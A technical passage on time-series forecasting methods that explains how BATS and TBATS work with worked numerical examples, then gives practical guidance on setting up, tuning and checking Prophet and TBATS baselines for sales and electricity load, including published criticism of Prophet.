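The worst problem is the number of starting values the method needs. Hourly data require 24 for the day and 168 for the week, or 192 in total, and half-hourly data require 48 + 336 = 384. J. W. Taylor and Snyder (2012), in *Forecasting intraday time series with multiple seasonal cycles*, called this feature unappealing. Each weekly value also gets only one new observation a week, so errors in the starting values can persist. If γ₂ is 0.1 and nothing else corrects an error, about a third of it remains after ten weeks. The daily and weekly patterns also overlap. Adding 10 megawatts to the daily 6 pm value and subtracting 10 from all seven weekly 6 pm values changes no forecast, so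 the data cannot determine all 192 values.

The method also needs whole-number periods because it looks up the value from exactly one period ago, such as 24 or 168 hours. Weekly data has no observation from 52.18 weeks ago.

Finally, the errors tend to come in runs. If the load is above the forecast at 5 pm, it will probably be above the forecast at 6 pm too. J. W. Taylor dealt with this by adding a simple autoregressive model for the errors.

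### From double-seasonal smoothing to BATS

De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder first generalised the method into BATS, which is TBATS without the trigonometric terms. BATS allows any number of seasonal patterns, with periods m₁, m₂ and so on.

BATS begins by transforming the data. If y(t) is the observation, the model works with

z(t) = (y(t)^ω − 1)/ω when ω is not zero, and z(t) = log y(t) when it is.

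With a power ω of 0.5, a load of 400 becomes (√400 − 1)/0.5 = 38. The inverse multiplies 38 by 0.5, adds 1 and squares the result, which gives (0.5 × 38 + 1)² = 20² = 400.

The Box-Cox transformation evens out fluctuations that grow with the level of the series. Suppose a series typically swings by 40 when it is at 400 and by 80 when it is at 1,600. With ω = 0.5, both swings become about 2 after the transformation. A log transformation (ω = 0) evens out swings that are a constant percentage of the level, and ω = 1 leaves the shape of the series unchanged. The data must be positive.

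The transformed series then follows these equations:

z(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + φb(t − 1) + Σ sᵢ(t − mᵢ) + d(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + φb(t − 1) + αd(t)

b(t) = (1 − φ)B + φb(t − 1) + βd(t)

sᵢ(t) = sᵢ(t − mᵢ) + γᵢd(t)

The parameter φ damps the trend, and B is the slope the trend returns to in the long run. If the current slope is 10, φ = 0.9 and B = 0, the forecast level rises by 9 in the next period, then by 8.1, then by 7.29, and levels off after a total rise of 90. With φ = 1, it would rise by 10 in every period, much as Prophet extends its last straight segment.

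The error d(t) can depend on its own past, through an ARMA model with p autoregressive and q moving-average terms:

d(t) = ρ₁d(t − 1) + … + ρₚd(t − p) + θ₁ε(t − 1) + … + θ_qε(t − q) + ε(t).

Only the innovation, ε(t), is unpredictable. The ARMA part lets the model use information in recent errors, which Prophet ignores. Suppose the last observation was 20 units above its forecast, p = 1, q = 0, ρ₁ = 0.8 and α = 0.1. Leaving aside the slope and seasonal updates, the level rises by 2 and the next error should be about 16, so the next forecast is 18 units higher than it would have been. The one after that is 16.4 units higher. The autoregressive part fades, but the level keeps rising by a tenth of each expected error, so the long-run forecast is 10 units higher.

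*Nonparametric and adaptive modeling of dynamic seasonality and trend* (2012) points out that the trend and the seasonal patterns in BATS and TBATS depend on the same error, d(t). The model therefore splits every error in the same proportions, which the smoothing parameters fix in advance, regardless of whether the trend or the season caused it.

BATS models the correlated errors and adds the transformation and the damping. It still needs the 192 starting values and whole-number periods, because its seasonal part is a list of values, one for each position in the cycle.

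### Rotating harmonics

TBATS represents seasonality with Fourier terms instead of a list of seasonal values. It stores two numbers for each harmonic and updates them after every observation, whereas Prophet's coefficients are fixed.

The two numbers work like the coordinates of a clock hand. The horizontal coordinate, s, is the harmonic's contribution to the next forecast. The vertical coordinate, s*, contributes nothing yet, but records where in its cycle the wave is. After each observation the hand turns by a fixed angle, and a fraction of the error shifts its tip:

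sⱼ(t) = sⱼ(t − 1) cos λⱼ + s*ⱼ(t − 1) sin λⱼ + γ₁d(t)

s*ⱼ(t) = −sⱼ(t − 1) sin λⱼ + s*ⱼ(t − 1) cos λⱼ + γ₂d(t)

The angle for harmonic j is λⱼ = 2πj/m, so harmonic j completes j cycles per period. Each seasonal pattern has its own γ₁ and γ₂, which all its harmonics share. In the equation for z(t), the seasonal part is now the sum of all the s values from time t − 1.

Take daily data with a weekly pattern, so m = 7, and a first harmonic that stands at (10, 0) before Monday. It adds 10 to Monday's forecast. The angle is 2π/7, with a cosine of 0.6235 and a sine of 0.7818. If Monday's forecast is exactly right, the harmonic moves to

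(10 × 0.6235, −10 × 0.7818) = (6.235, −7.818),

and it adds 6.235 to Tuesday's forecast. Further turns give −2.225 for Wednesday, −9.010 for Thursday and for Friday, −2.225 for Saturday and 6.235 for Sunday. On the following Monday the hand is back at (10, 0).

If Monday's value is 5 units above the forecast, with γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 0, the error adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the first coordinate. This moves the harmonic to (6.285, −7.818) and raises Tuesday's forecast by 0.05. The added amount then rotates with the harmonic, so it raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.031, lowers Friday's and Saturday's by 0.045 each, and raises every later Tuesday's by 0.05.

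TBATS has a second smoothing parameter because, without it, an error on Monday changes the forecast for Tuesday the most. With γ₁ = 0.0062 and γ₂ = −0.0078, the same error would have its full effect of 0.05 on later Mondays. One pair of parameters cannot align several harmonics exactly, so the fitted values are a compromise.

If both smoothing parameters are zero, the harmonic repeats unchanged, as it does in Prophet and in the regressions on Fourier terms that OTexts compares with TBATS. If a utility's evening peak moves later as customers install solar panels, the model needs nonzero values to follow the change.

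The harmonics also spread the effect of an error across several hours. In BATS, an error at 6 pm changes only the seasonal value for 6 pm. In a TBATS model with five harmonics for the day, γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 0, an error of 5 at 6 pm raises the daily pattern by 0.25 at 7 pm and by about 0.16 at 6 pm and 8 pm, and leaves 5 pm and 9 pm unchanged. This spreading suits electricity load, where neighbouring hours tend to move together. It is a drawback for a shop that opens at nine, because an error in the first hour of trading can also change the forecast for the hour before it opens.

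Each harmonic needs only two starting values, so five harmonics for the daily pattern and six for the weekly pattern need 22 starting values instead of 192. The seasonal period m also no longer has to be a whole number, because it only sets the angle. With weekly data and m = 52.18, the first harmonic has turned about 358.8 degrees after 52 weeks and completes the circle early in the next week, so the pattern stays in step with the calendar.

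The savings come from leaving out fast waves, so there are none when a weekly cycle in daily data uses all three of its harmonics. Similarly, Kolassa and colleagues find in *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* that ordinary day-of-week variables are adequate for short cycles and harmonics are more useful for long ones.

### Reading the label

De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder summarise a fitted model as TBATS(ω, φ, p, q, {m₁, k₁}, {m₂, k₂}, …), where kᵢ is the number of harmonics for the period mᵢ. An hourly load model might be

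TBATS(0.5, 0.9, 1, 2, {24, 5}, {168, 6}).

This TBATS model has a Box-Cox power of 0.5 and a damping parameter of 0.9. Its errors depend on one past error and two past innovations. It uses five harmonics for the daily cycle and six for the weekly cycle.

The R software puts p and q before φ and would print the same model as TBATS(0.5, {1,2}, 0.9, {<24,5>, <168,6>}). *Advanced forecasting methods*, a set of university course slides, gives a real example for monthly accidental deaths in the United States: TBATS(1, {0,0}, -, {<12,5>}). The power of 1 means no transformation, the zeros mean no ARMA terms, and the dash means no damping parameter. Five harmonics model the yearly pattern.

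Someone who reads an R label in the paper's order will mistake the number of autoregressive terms for the damping parameter. The label also omits the smoothing parameters, which determine how fast the level and the seasonal patterns adapt.

### From the transformed scale back to sales or load

TBATS computes a forecast by adding up its components and reversing the Box-Cox transformation. Suppose the hourly load model has a level of 38 and a slope of 0.2, which damping reduces to 0.18. The daily harmonics add up to 3 and the weekly ones to −1, and the ARMA part predicts an error of 0.5. The total is 40.68, so the forecast load is (0.5 × 40.68 + 1)², or about 455. For later hours, the software advances the harmonics, damps the slope further, sets future innovations to zero and adds up the components again.

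This forecast is a median. The model assumes normal innovations, so half of the possible outcomes on the transformed scale lie above the forecast and half below. Reversing the transformation keeps the outcomes in the same order, so half still lie on each side. The forecast is no longer their mean, however, because the reverse transformation stretches high values more than low ones.

For example, if the transformed forecast is 38 with a standard deviation of 4, the median load is 400 and the mean is 404. An 80% interval runs from 32.9 to 43.1 on the transformed scale and from 304 to 509 on the original scale, where the upper limit is further from the median than the lower limit. Hyndman notes in his blog post *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (Hyndsight, 2014) that the interval keeps its coverage, for the same reason that the median remains a median.

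A 1% difference between the mean and the median is harmless in most uses, but the difference grows quickly with the uncertainty. With a log transformation and a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median. A retailer who adds up daily medians to order a month's stock would order too little on average. The R function has an option that returns means instead. The choice also matters when comparing methods, because the median minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error.

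In practice, forecasting the mean does not always give the lowest squared error. *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?* examined many monthly series of industrial production and retail turnover and found that, at short horizons, simply reversing the transformation typically gave a lower mean squared error than the theoretically optimal correction. One step ahead, the transformation significantly improved forecasts in about a fifth of the series, usually as a logarithm, and the evidence for it weakened at longer horizons.

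### Estimating the parameters and starting values

The hourly load model has 11 parameters: the power, the damping parameter, α, β, four seasonal smoothing parameters and three ARMA coefficients. It also needs 24 starting values, two for the level and slope and 22 for the harmonics, whereas BATS would need 194. These counts assume that the long-run slope B is zero. A numerical search over all 35 TBATS values would be slow and could easily miss the best ones.

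De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder search only over the 11 parameters. Once those are fixed, every one-step error is a linear function of the starting values, so ordinary least squares can find the best starting values.

Simple exponential smoothing shows why. Take α = 0.3, an unknown starting level L, and observations of 10, 12 and 11. The first error is 10 − L. The level then becomes 0.7L + 3, so the second error is 9 − 0.7L, and by the same steps the third is 5.3 − 0.49L. Minimising the sum of the three squared errors is a regression of 10, 9 and 5.3 on 1, 0.7 and 0.49:

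L = (10 × 1 + 9 × 0.7 + 5.3 × 0.49) / (1² + 0.7² + 0.49²) = 18.897/1.7301 ≈ 10.9.

In TBATS the regression has 24 unknowns instead of one, but it still has an exact solution. The numerical search tries a set of the 11 parameters, solves the regression, computes the innovations and moves on to a better set. It minimises

n log Σ ε(t)² − 2(ω − 1) Σ log y(t),

which is minus twice the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The second sum prevents a false improvement. A power of 0.5 turns 400 into 38 and shrinks the errors along with the data, so without this term the search would favour whichever power made the numbers smallest.

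These innovations are one-step-ahead forecast errors. A utility that forecasts hourly load for all of tomorrow needs accurate forecasts up to 24 steps ahead, and the parameters that work best for the next hour may not work best for the whole day. For instance, a high α helps the model adjust to a passing cloud's effect on load in the next hour, but it also carries that effect into tomorrow's forecast. This conflict would disappear with enough data if the model were correct, but no real load series follows these equations exactly.

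### Prediction intervals from a formula

Prophet obtains its intervals by simulating future changes of trend. TBATS has a formula for the variance on the transformed scale. An innovation affects all later forecasts through the level, the slope, the harmonics and the ARMA terms. If cⱼ is the share of it that is still present j steps later, and σ is the standard deviation of the innovations, the variance h steps ahead is

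σ²(1 + c₁² + c₂² + … + c²ₕ₋₁).

If the model updates only a level, every cⱼ equals α. For σ = 4 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation grows from 4 one hour ahead to about 6.5 one week (168 hours) ahead.

Adding an undamped slope changes cⱼ to α + βj, because a small correction to the slope adds up over the horizon. Even with β = 0.01, the standard deviation after a week is about 55. Damping with φ = 0.9 reduces it to about 10. The width of a long-range interval depends heavily on β and φ, which are fitted for one-step-ahead performance.

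*Advanced forecasting methods* warns that TBATS intervals are "often too wide". This is surprising because the formula treats the estimated parameters as exact, which by itself makes intervals too narrow. A slope that keeps absorbing noise may explain the extra width, at least for long horizons. Intervals that are too wide lead the retailer to hold too much safety stock.

### Choosing the harmonics and ARMA orders

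TBATS selects the number of harmonics, the ARMA orders, and whether to include the transformation, trend and damping. It compares candidate models and selects the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter and starting value.

Each additional harmonic adds two starting values, which raises the AIC penalty by 4 points. In a series of 1,000 observations, reducing the sum of squared innovations by about 0.4% offsets that penalty. With 7,605 observations, 0.05% is enough. Long series can therefore end up with many harmonics that hardly affect the forecasts. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos report the same tendency for regressions on Fourier terms. In OTexts, they set the number of terms by hand for the bank's call data because a corrected version of the AIC tends to choose too many when the period is long.

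Trying every combination would take too long, so the search goes one seasonal pattern at a time. In the paper's procedure, F-tests on a preliminary regression suggest how many harmonics to start with, and the AIC decides how many to add. The R function takes a different route, which Slava Razbash, who signs its source code as srazbash, in *TBATS model*, laid out in these steps:

1. For a long period, fit models with five, six and seven harmonics. Continue in the direction of the lowest AIC, one harmonic at a time, until the AIC rises. For a period that allows six harmonics or fewer, start at the maximum and work down.
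2. With the harmonics fixed, try up to six combinations: with and without the transformation, each with no trend, a plain trend or a damped trend.
3. For each combination, pass the errors to an automatic ARIMA routine that proposes p and q. Refit the whole model with those ARMA terms and keep them only if the AIC falls.
4. Compare the best result with a model that has no seasonality at all, and return whichever has the lower AIC.

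Because the search stops at the first rise, it can miss a useful harmonic that comes after a useless one. Two papers that report "TBATS" results for the same data may be using different models if one follows the published procedure and the other uses the R package.

The R code has a further rule for periods that fit into each other, such as the day and week in hourly load. A wave with seven cycles a week is identical to a wave with one cycle a day, so including both would bring back the overlap that was a problem in double-seasonal smoothing. OTexts drops the duplicate in its regression for the bank calls. The fifth weekly wave in that data equals the first daily one, so four of the five weekly pairs remain.

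Razbash's code instead stops the weekly harmonics just before the first one that duplicates a daily harmonic. With periods of 24 and 168, that leaves six. It also excludes waves with 8, 9 or 10 cycles a week, which duplicate no daily harmonic and which the model would need to give Sunday a different hourly shape from Monday. The fastest remaining weekly wave has a 28-hour cycle, so TBATS in R has the same trouble with Sunday's morning peak as Prophet does with its default settings. The level and the daily harmonics adapt a little during the weekend, and then have to adapt back on Monday.

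### Three tests against BATS

De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder tried TBATS on three series that older smoothing methods could not handle well. For each series, they fitted TBATS and BATS to the earlier part and compared the two models' forecasts of the rest.

| Series | Observations | Seasonal periods | Parameters in TBATS | Parameters in BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gasoline supplied, weekly | 745 | 52.18 | 23 | 60 |
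| Calls to a bank, every five minutes | 10,140 | 169 and 845 | 102 | 1,026 |
| Turkish electricity demand, daily | about 3,300 | 7, 354.37 and 365.25 | 79 | 735 |

The parameter counts include the starting values, which explain nearly all of the difference between BATS and TBATS. For the bank calls, BATS needs 169 + 845 = 1,014 starting seasonal values. The training data covered the first nine weeks, or 7,605 observations, so BATS had only nine observations from which to estimate the weekly value for each position in the week. TBATS forecast more accurately than BATS in all three studies.

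The gasoline series has a single seasonal pattern, so it mainly tests how the models handle a fractional period. BATS had to round 52.18 weeks to 52. But the harmonics in TBATS also cut the number of parameters by more than half, and the comparison cannot separate the two advantages. With 60 parameters to estimate from 484 weeks of data, little more than nine years, BATS might have done worse even if a year had exactly 52 weeks.

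Turkish electricity demand follows two calendars. Work and weather follow the Gregorian year of 365.25 days, while religious holidays follow the Islamic Hijri year, which averages 354.37 days. Unlike Prophet, TBATS accepts no list of holiday dates and no other outside variables, as OTexts notes, so a second annual cycle is its only way to represent the religious holidays. (The series is sometimes misplaced in later work: *Forecasting of Multiple Seasonal Categorical Time Series Using Fourier Series* (2026), which adapts the TBATS harmonics to forecast air-quality categories in Kolkata, describes it as Australian.)

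Two such similar cycles are hard to tell apart. They drift apart by about 11 days a year, or 65 days over the roughly six years of fitting data, which is less than a fifth of a cycle. Over that time, a slow wave in one calendar looks much like a slow wave in the other, so the model can distinguish them only by the faster harmonics. Those harmonics still blur a holiday of three or four days, as Prophet's yearly waves would. The result is good evidence that representing two calendars with 79 parameters works better than using 735, but it does not show that harmonics describe moving holidays better than a list of dates would.

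All three studies compared TBATS only with BATS. They included no results for a seasonal naive forecast, an ARIMA model or a regression on fixed Fourier terms. For the bank calls, the Fourier regression in OTexts needs only 33 parameters, but it uses a longer stretch of the series and has no accuracy figures to compare with those of TBATS. The studies support using rotating harmonics instead of long lists of seasonal values, but they do not show whether a seasonal pattern that changes over time forecasts better than a fixed one like Prophet's.

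De Livera tested other parts of the model more widely in *Automatic forecasting with a modified exponential smoothing state space framework* (2010). That version combined exponential smoothing with the Box-Cox transformation and ARMA errors. Its accuracy was competitive with the best entries on series from the M and M3 competitions, two large public forecasting contests. Those series had one seasonal pattern or none, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model forecasts hourly load, where the rotating harmonics matter most.

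## Setting up a Prophet baseline and checking it

The R function for TBATS chooses its transformation, trend and harmonics by comparing AIC values. Prophet instead fits the model that the analyst specifies and uses default settings for everything else, so two analysts who run it on the same series can get quite different forecasts.

Suppose a retailer has three years of daily sales and wants a forecast for the next 30 days. Prophet needs a table with a column of dates and a column of sales. If the analyst specifies nothing else, it fits a linear trend with additive yearly and weekly patterns and no holiday effects. *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026), the manual for the R package, gives the rules for including each pattern. A yearly pattern requires at least two years of history. A weekly pattern requires two weeks of observations less than seven days apart,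 and a daily pattern requires two days of observations less than a day apart.

The retailer should keep the result of this default run. Comparing it with a later, adjusted run shows how much accuracy came from the analyst's knowledge of the business.

### Choosing the trend and the seasonality

The default linear trend suits most sales series over a few months, but it has no lower limit. If a product sells 40 units a day and its trend falls by 0.2 units a day, the trend reaches zero after 200 days and then turns negative. The logistic trend avoids this with a floor but also needs a ceiling, which the retailer may have no good way to estimate. *Advanced forecast model configuration*, Grafana's settings guide for monitoring software that includes Prophet, recommends the third option, a flat trend, only to users who are certain that the trend is constant.

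Prophet treats seasonal effects as additive by default. Facebook's *multiplicative seasonality*, a page of the Prophet documentation, shows how this can fail using air passenger numbers. The fitted yearly swings are too large at the start of the series and too small at the end, because the real swings grew with the trend. The retailer can check for this by comparing the December peak in the first and last years. If December was 60 units above an average of 200 and later 90 units above an average of 300, the effect was 30% both times, and the multiplicative setting is the better choice.

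That setting also makes holiday effects multiplicative. Since version 1.1.5, Python users have been able to choose the holiday mode separately, but the R package has no such option.

### Holidays, outside variables and bad data

A single command adds a country's public holidays, but a retailer will usually need to extend the list. For example, the US list in Facebook's *Modeling Holidays and Special Events* includes Thanksgiving and Columbus Day but not Black Friday. To cover Black Friday, the analyst can enter Thanksgiving by hand with a window that ends one day later. The built-in list works for only one country per model, although Python users can also generate lists for individual states and provinces.

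With three years of data, the model estimates the effect of each annual holiday from three observations, and the default prior hardly shrinks the estimate. In its current holiday example, Facebook reduces the prior scale from 10 to 0.05, which lowers the Super Bowl effect on game day from 1.20 to 0.96 but barely changes the playoff effect, from 1.22 to 1.21. This is expected because the history contains far fewer Super Bowls than playoff games.

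An extra regressor is a variable, such as price or temperature, that the analyst adds to the model. Prophet estimates one coefficient for it, so its effect has to be a straight line. A utility whose load rises in both cold and hot weather should therefore enter two regressors, for example degrees below 15°C and degrees above 22°C.

Prophet also needs the regressor's values for every future date. A retailer knows its future prices and promotions because it sets them. Temperature requires a weather forecast, whose errors carry over into the load forecast. If each degree adds 10 megawatts and the temperature forecast has a standard error of 2 degrees, the load forecast gains a standard error of 20 megawatts. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 15 megawatts brings the total to 25, but Prophet's interval reflects only the 15 because it treats the temperatures as exact. Facebook advises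 against forecasting a regressor with a time-series model unless the regressor is easier to forecast than the series itself.

The same issue can spoil a test on past data. If the analyst supplies the observed temperatures, Prophet gets information that nobody had on the forecast date. A fair test uses the weather forecasts issued at the time.

Outliers need attention before the first serious run. Facebook demonstrates two problems they cause, using daily visits to a Wikipedia article. In the first example, a block of bad data in 2010 leaves the point forecast reasonable but makes the intervals far too wide, because Prophet fits the block with trend changes and then simulates similar changes in the future. In the second, extreme values in June 2015 distort the yearly pattern, so the error returns every June. Marking the bad values as missing fixes both problems, since Prophet can fit a series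 with gaps.

The analyst can also mark days when a product was out of stock as missing, because zero sales on those days reflect a lack of supply, and a retailer usually wants to forecast demand. The analyst should clean only the training data and use the same rule for every method in the comparison. Removing hard-to-forecast days from the test data would make all the methods look better than they are.

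A long disruption is harder to deal with. Facebook's *Handling Shocks* uses daily pedestrian counts from central Melbourne, which fell sharply in the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021. With default settings, the trend follows the drops and recoveries, and the forecast for 2022 is too optimistic. Entering the four lockdowns as holidays that will not recur gives a more moderate trend.

Each day of a holiday window has its own effect, so those four lockdowns add 208 coefficients to the model. With the default prior, each coefficient absorbs almost everything unusual about its day, much as if the analyst had deleted the day. But the 208 days remain in the data as observations with almost no error, which makes the model's noise estimate too low, by about 7% in four years of daily data. Marking the days as missing avoids this, but the analyst then gets no estimate of the lockdowns' effects.

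### Defaults and tuning ranges

The main settings left to tune are the prior scales and the position of the changepoints. Grafana suggests a range of 0.001 to 0.5 for the changepoint prior scale, and the tuning tool AutoProphet uses the same range as an example in *Source code for zoo.chronos.autots.model.auto_prophet*. Business Science's R package documentation, *Tuning Parameters for Prophet Models*, gives much wider default ranges.

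| Setting | Prophet's default | Grafana | Business Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidate changepoints | 25 | – | 0–50 |
| Share of history with changepoints | 0.8 | 0.01–1 (allowed) | 0.6–0.9 |
| Changepoint prior scale | 0.05 | 0.001–0.5 (suggested) | 0.001–100 |
| Seasonality prior scale | 10 | 0.01–10 (allowed) | 0.001–100 |
| Holiday prior scale | 10 | 0.01–10 (allowed) | 0.001–100 |
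| Interval width | 80% | 1–100% (allowed) | – |

The upper end of the wide range is of little use for changepoints. In the earlier shop example, a slope change of −1.5 units a day added 10 to the quantity that Prophet minimises. With a prior scale of 100, the same change would add 0.005, so the trend could bend almost freely.

The changepoint prior scale deserves most of the tuning effort. Facebook's *trend changepoints* advises adjusting it rather than the number of changepoints. The seasonality prior scale matters much less for a long daily series. With three years of data and noise at 5% of the series' maximum, a scale of 0.01 shrinks each yearly wave by only about 4%. Scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 give practically the same fit, so trying all four values compares only about two different models.

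The recommended number of weekly harmonics (sine and cosine pairs) depends on the measurement interval. Grafana recommends 10 to 25 when weekdays and weekends differ strongly, but its software takes measurements every five minutes by default. The usual three can already fit any weekly pattern in daily sales. The larger number is useful for hourly load because it lets Sunday have a different hourly shape from Monday.

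To choose among settings, the analyst can use Prophet's cross-validation function, which refits the model at several past cutoff dates and forecasts from each. By default, the first training period is three times the horizon, so a 30-day horizon gives only 90 days of training data. The function copies the seasonal patterns from the model of the full series, so it would fit a yearly pattern to those 90 days. Setting the first training period to 730 days avoids this. With the default spacing of 15 days, three years of data then provide 23 cutoffs.

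Trying four changepoint scales, four seasonality scales and both seasonal modes gives 32 settings. Testing each one at 23 cutoffs takes 736 fits, or about 12 minutes if each fit takes one second. For 1,000 products, the same search would take 204 hours on a single processor. A company with many products might tune on a sample, or drop most of the seasonality scales.

A report on a Prophet baseline should give the errors of both the default run and the tuned run. For the tuning, it should state the settings tried, the number of cutoffs, the error measure used to choose the final settings and the computing time. If a researcher tries 200 configurations of a neural network and one of Prophet, some of the network's advantage may come from the larger search. The report should also include the software version, the holiday list and any data cleaning, which another analyst would need to reproduce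 the forecast.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Plotting the forecast with the last year of data reveals many problems, such as a forecast that climbs or falls much faster than the series did over most of its history. Prophet extends its last slope indefinitely, and a temporary boom or slump may have set that slope. An extra 0.5 units a day adds 15 units after 30 days but more than 180 after a year. Prophet has no setting to damp the slope, though TBATS does. The analyst can lower the changepoint prior scale, mark the boom or slump as a one-off event, or try a flat trend. If these versions give very different forecasts for next year, the data do not determine the trend well enough to forecast that far ahead reliably.

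Raising the share of the history that can contain changepoints may make this problem worse. With the default of 0.8 and three years of data, the last possible changepoint is 219 days before the end of the data. Facebook chose this default to leave enough data for projecting the trend and to avoid fitting fluctuations at the end. At 0.9, the last slope may be estimated from half as many days, which makes its standard error almost three times as large. The higher value is still right when a lasting change in growth began a few months ago, since the default model may miss it.

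A second visible fault is a gap between the last observations and the start of the forecast. Suppose a competitor closed 20 days ago and the shop's sales jumped by 30 units a day. The jump would raise the end of a straight line fitted to the last 219 days by only about 10 units, so the forecast would start about 20 units too low. An additional changepoint is a poor remedy for this shift in level because it changes the slope. A better remedy is a regressor that equals 0 before the closure and 1 from then on, including all future dates.

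When the gap has no known cause, the analyst can predict Prophet's errors with a simple autoregressive model and add the predicted errors to Prophet's forecast. With a coefficient of 0.8, the correction fades to almost nothing within two weeks, so it helps a forecast of tomorrow's sales much more than a 90-day forecast. The combined forecast is no longer plain Prophet, so a report should list it separately.

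The analyst can check whether the residuals, the differences between the actual values and the fitted curve, are correlated with those one day and one week earlier. With 1,095 days of independent errors, about 95% of such correlations would fall between −0.06 and 0.06. A high correlation at one day suggests a missing variable, such as the weather, or a need for the autoregressive correction. A high correlation at seven days suggests that the weekly pattern has changed.

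When the weekly pattern changes, the analyst can use a conditional seasonality, which applies only on dates the analyst marks. In the Melbourne example, Facebook fitted separate weekly patterns for the periods before and after the start of the pandemic. The weekly peak in foot traffic moved from Friday to Saturday, and a single pattern would have averaged the two periods.

The yearly pattern is hard to estimate from a short history. By default, Prophet leaves it out when there are less than two years of data, but an analyst can force it on. With one year of data, each date appears only once, so the model cannot distinguish a regular June peak from a single successful promotion in June. A sign of this problem is a yearly curve with a bump for every unusual fortnight, all of which the forecast repeats.

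Without a yearly pattern, the trend may follow the season, so that a forecast made in early December extends the pre-Christmas rise into January. Grafana warns of the same effect when the changepoint prior scale is too large. A compromise is to allow two or three yearly waves instead of ten and use a small changepoint prior scale. The analyst should also check the result against last year's values, which need no model.

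Prediction intervals need a separate check, because a good point forecast can come with bad intervals. The cross-validation output includes their coverage, the share of actual values that fell inside. If an 80% interval contains 95% of them, the likely causes are a changepoint prior scale that is too large or outliers that the model has fitted as trend changes. In another Melbourne run, Facebook raised the scale from 0.05 to 1 and placed 15 of the 25 changepoints after January 2020. The forecast trend hardly changed, but the intervals became much wider.

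If an 80% interval contains only 60% of the values, the trend may be too stiff, or the model may have too many coefficients for the data and so underestimate the noise. Errors in the seasonal estimates may also be the cause. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling includes the uncertainty in those estimates, and Facebook's example uses 300 samples. It is slow, so few people will want to use it for thousands of products. A faster option is to base the interval on Prophet's cross-validation errors at the same horizon.

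Before comparing interval widths, the analyst should check that all the methods use the same nominal coverage. Prophet's default is 80% and Grafana's is 95%. With normal errors, a 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as an 80% interval from the same model.

### The case against Prophet

Prophet's popularity has brought it unusually sharp criticism. The best-known attack is *Is Facebook’s “Prophet” the Time-Series Messiah, or Just a Very Naughty Boy?*, an essay on Data Science Central by Peter Cotton, who runs the forecasting site Microprediction. Tyler Blume, who develops rival methods, summarised it on the Slack channel of Nixtla, a forecasting software company. By Blume's account, Cotton reviewed published comparisons and found favourable results for Prophet only in small, isolated examples.

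Blume's own main objection is that Prophet does not track the level of a series, so its forecasts can stay too high or too low for a long time. Blume also complained that Prophet leaves too much signal in the residuals, takes about a second to fit one series despite the words "at scale" in the paper's title, and was seldom selected when Blume's former system chose among several methods for each series.

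Manuel, a contributor to Nixtla's statsforecast package, defended Prophet. In Manuel's experience, Prophet often beats a combination of ARIMA and seasonal decomposition on series with a clear trend and several clear seasonal patterns. Manuel argued that Cotton's benchmarks contain no such series and that ignoring the residuals can make a model more robust to noise. Blume replied that these series are easy to forecast and that other methods do better on them too.

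Manuel is right that a benchmark of series without seasonality is weak evidence of Prophet's value to a retailer. But that doesn't show that Prophet beats other seasonal methods on retail data, and neither side gave error figures. The objection about level follows from the model's equations, so it doesn't depend on any benchmark. It applies most strongly to short horizons.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos judge Prophet less harshly in their forecasting textbook. They credit it with being fully automatic and faster to fit than regressions with Fourier terms and ARIMA errors, but find that it is rarely more accurate than the alternatives. In one of their two examples, quarterly cement production, exponential smoothing and ARIMA both did better. Quarterly data have no weekly pattern and few holiday effects, so that example barely tests Prophet's strengths. Hyndman also co-developed TBATS and the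 R package that Prophet often replaced at Facebook.

Taylor and Letham had accepted part of this criticism in advance. In their 2017 paper, they explain that they deliberately chose curve fitting, giving up the ability to model dependence between successive values in exchange for a model that analysts could understand and adjust. According to the documentation, users should not expect the intervals to have accurate coverage. The maintainers have also dealt with some of the complaints about speed. Two updates in 2022 and 2023 made simulating intervals three to seven times faster and prediction up to ten times faster, according to the release notes in the Prophet README. No release has given the model a level that adapts to recent errors.

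### NeuralProphet

NeuralProphet keeps Prophet's trend, seasonal and holiday components and adds autoregression, so that recent values affect the forecast. The autoregressive part can be a linear regression or a small neural network. The interface closely follows Prophet's, and the documentation repeats Facebook's explanation of multiplicative seasonality almost word for word.

Oskar Triebe and colleagues, who developed NeuralProphet, compared it with Prophet in a 2021 paper. On artificial series with known components, NeuralProphet recovered the components at least as well as Prophet. On a varied collection of real series, its error was 55 to 92% lower than Prophet's for short and medium horizons.

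Those are large gains, but autoregression alone can produce them. If successive errors of the fitted curve have a correlation of 0.9, a one-parameter correction based on the latest error reduces the next day's error by 56%, and by 86% if the correlation is 0.99. The naive forecast also benefits from this strong dependence. The result therefore confirms that Prophet is a weak baseline for short horizons, but it is poor evidence for neural networks. A stricter test would have compared NeuralProphet with Prophet plus the autoregressive correction.

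### Software versions and maintenance

Prophet has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released on 1 August, according to a 2026 notice in its README. The maintainers plan no new features, but they will accept bug fixes, dependency updates, and changes that bring the R version level with the Python one. The last addition to the model, in 1.4.0, lets Python users use another Prophet model to supply a regressor's values.

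Prophet is still maintained. Its Python package reached version 1.5.0 on PyPI, the Python package index, in October 2026. The R package on CRAN, the R package archive, is further behind at version 1.1.7, from January 2026, and the README describes the CRAN version as "fairly outdated".

A frozen model is mostly an advantage for a baseline, because this year's results should still be comparable with next year's. The version still matters, since holiday lists change and bug fixes can affect a test. For example, version 1.5.0 corrects a cross-validation fault in models where several seasonal patterns share a condition. An hourly load model with separate daily patterns for working days and weekends may need that correction if it uses the same conditions for another pattern.

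## Setting up a TBATS baseline and checking it

TBATS requires fewer decisions from the analyst than Prophet does. The R function needs only the series and its seasonal periods, and tries the other options itself. It can still go wrong without an obvious sign, mostly because of how it handles imperfect data and searches for a model.

Suppose a utility has several years of hourly load for one town and wants a forecast for the next 24 hours.

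### Which periods to declare and how much history to keep

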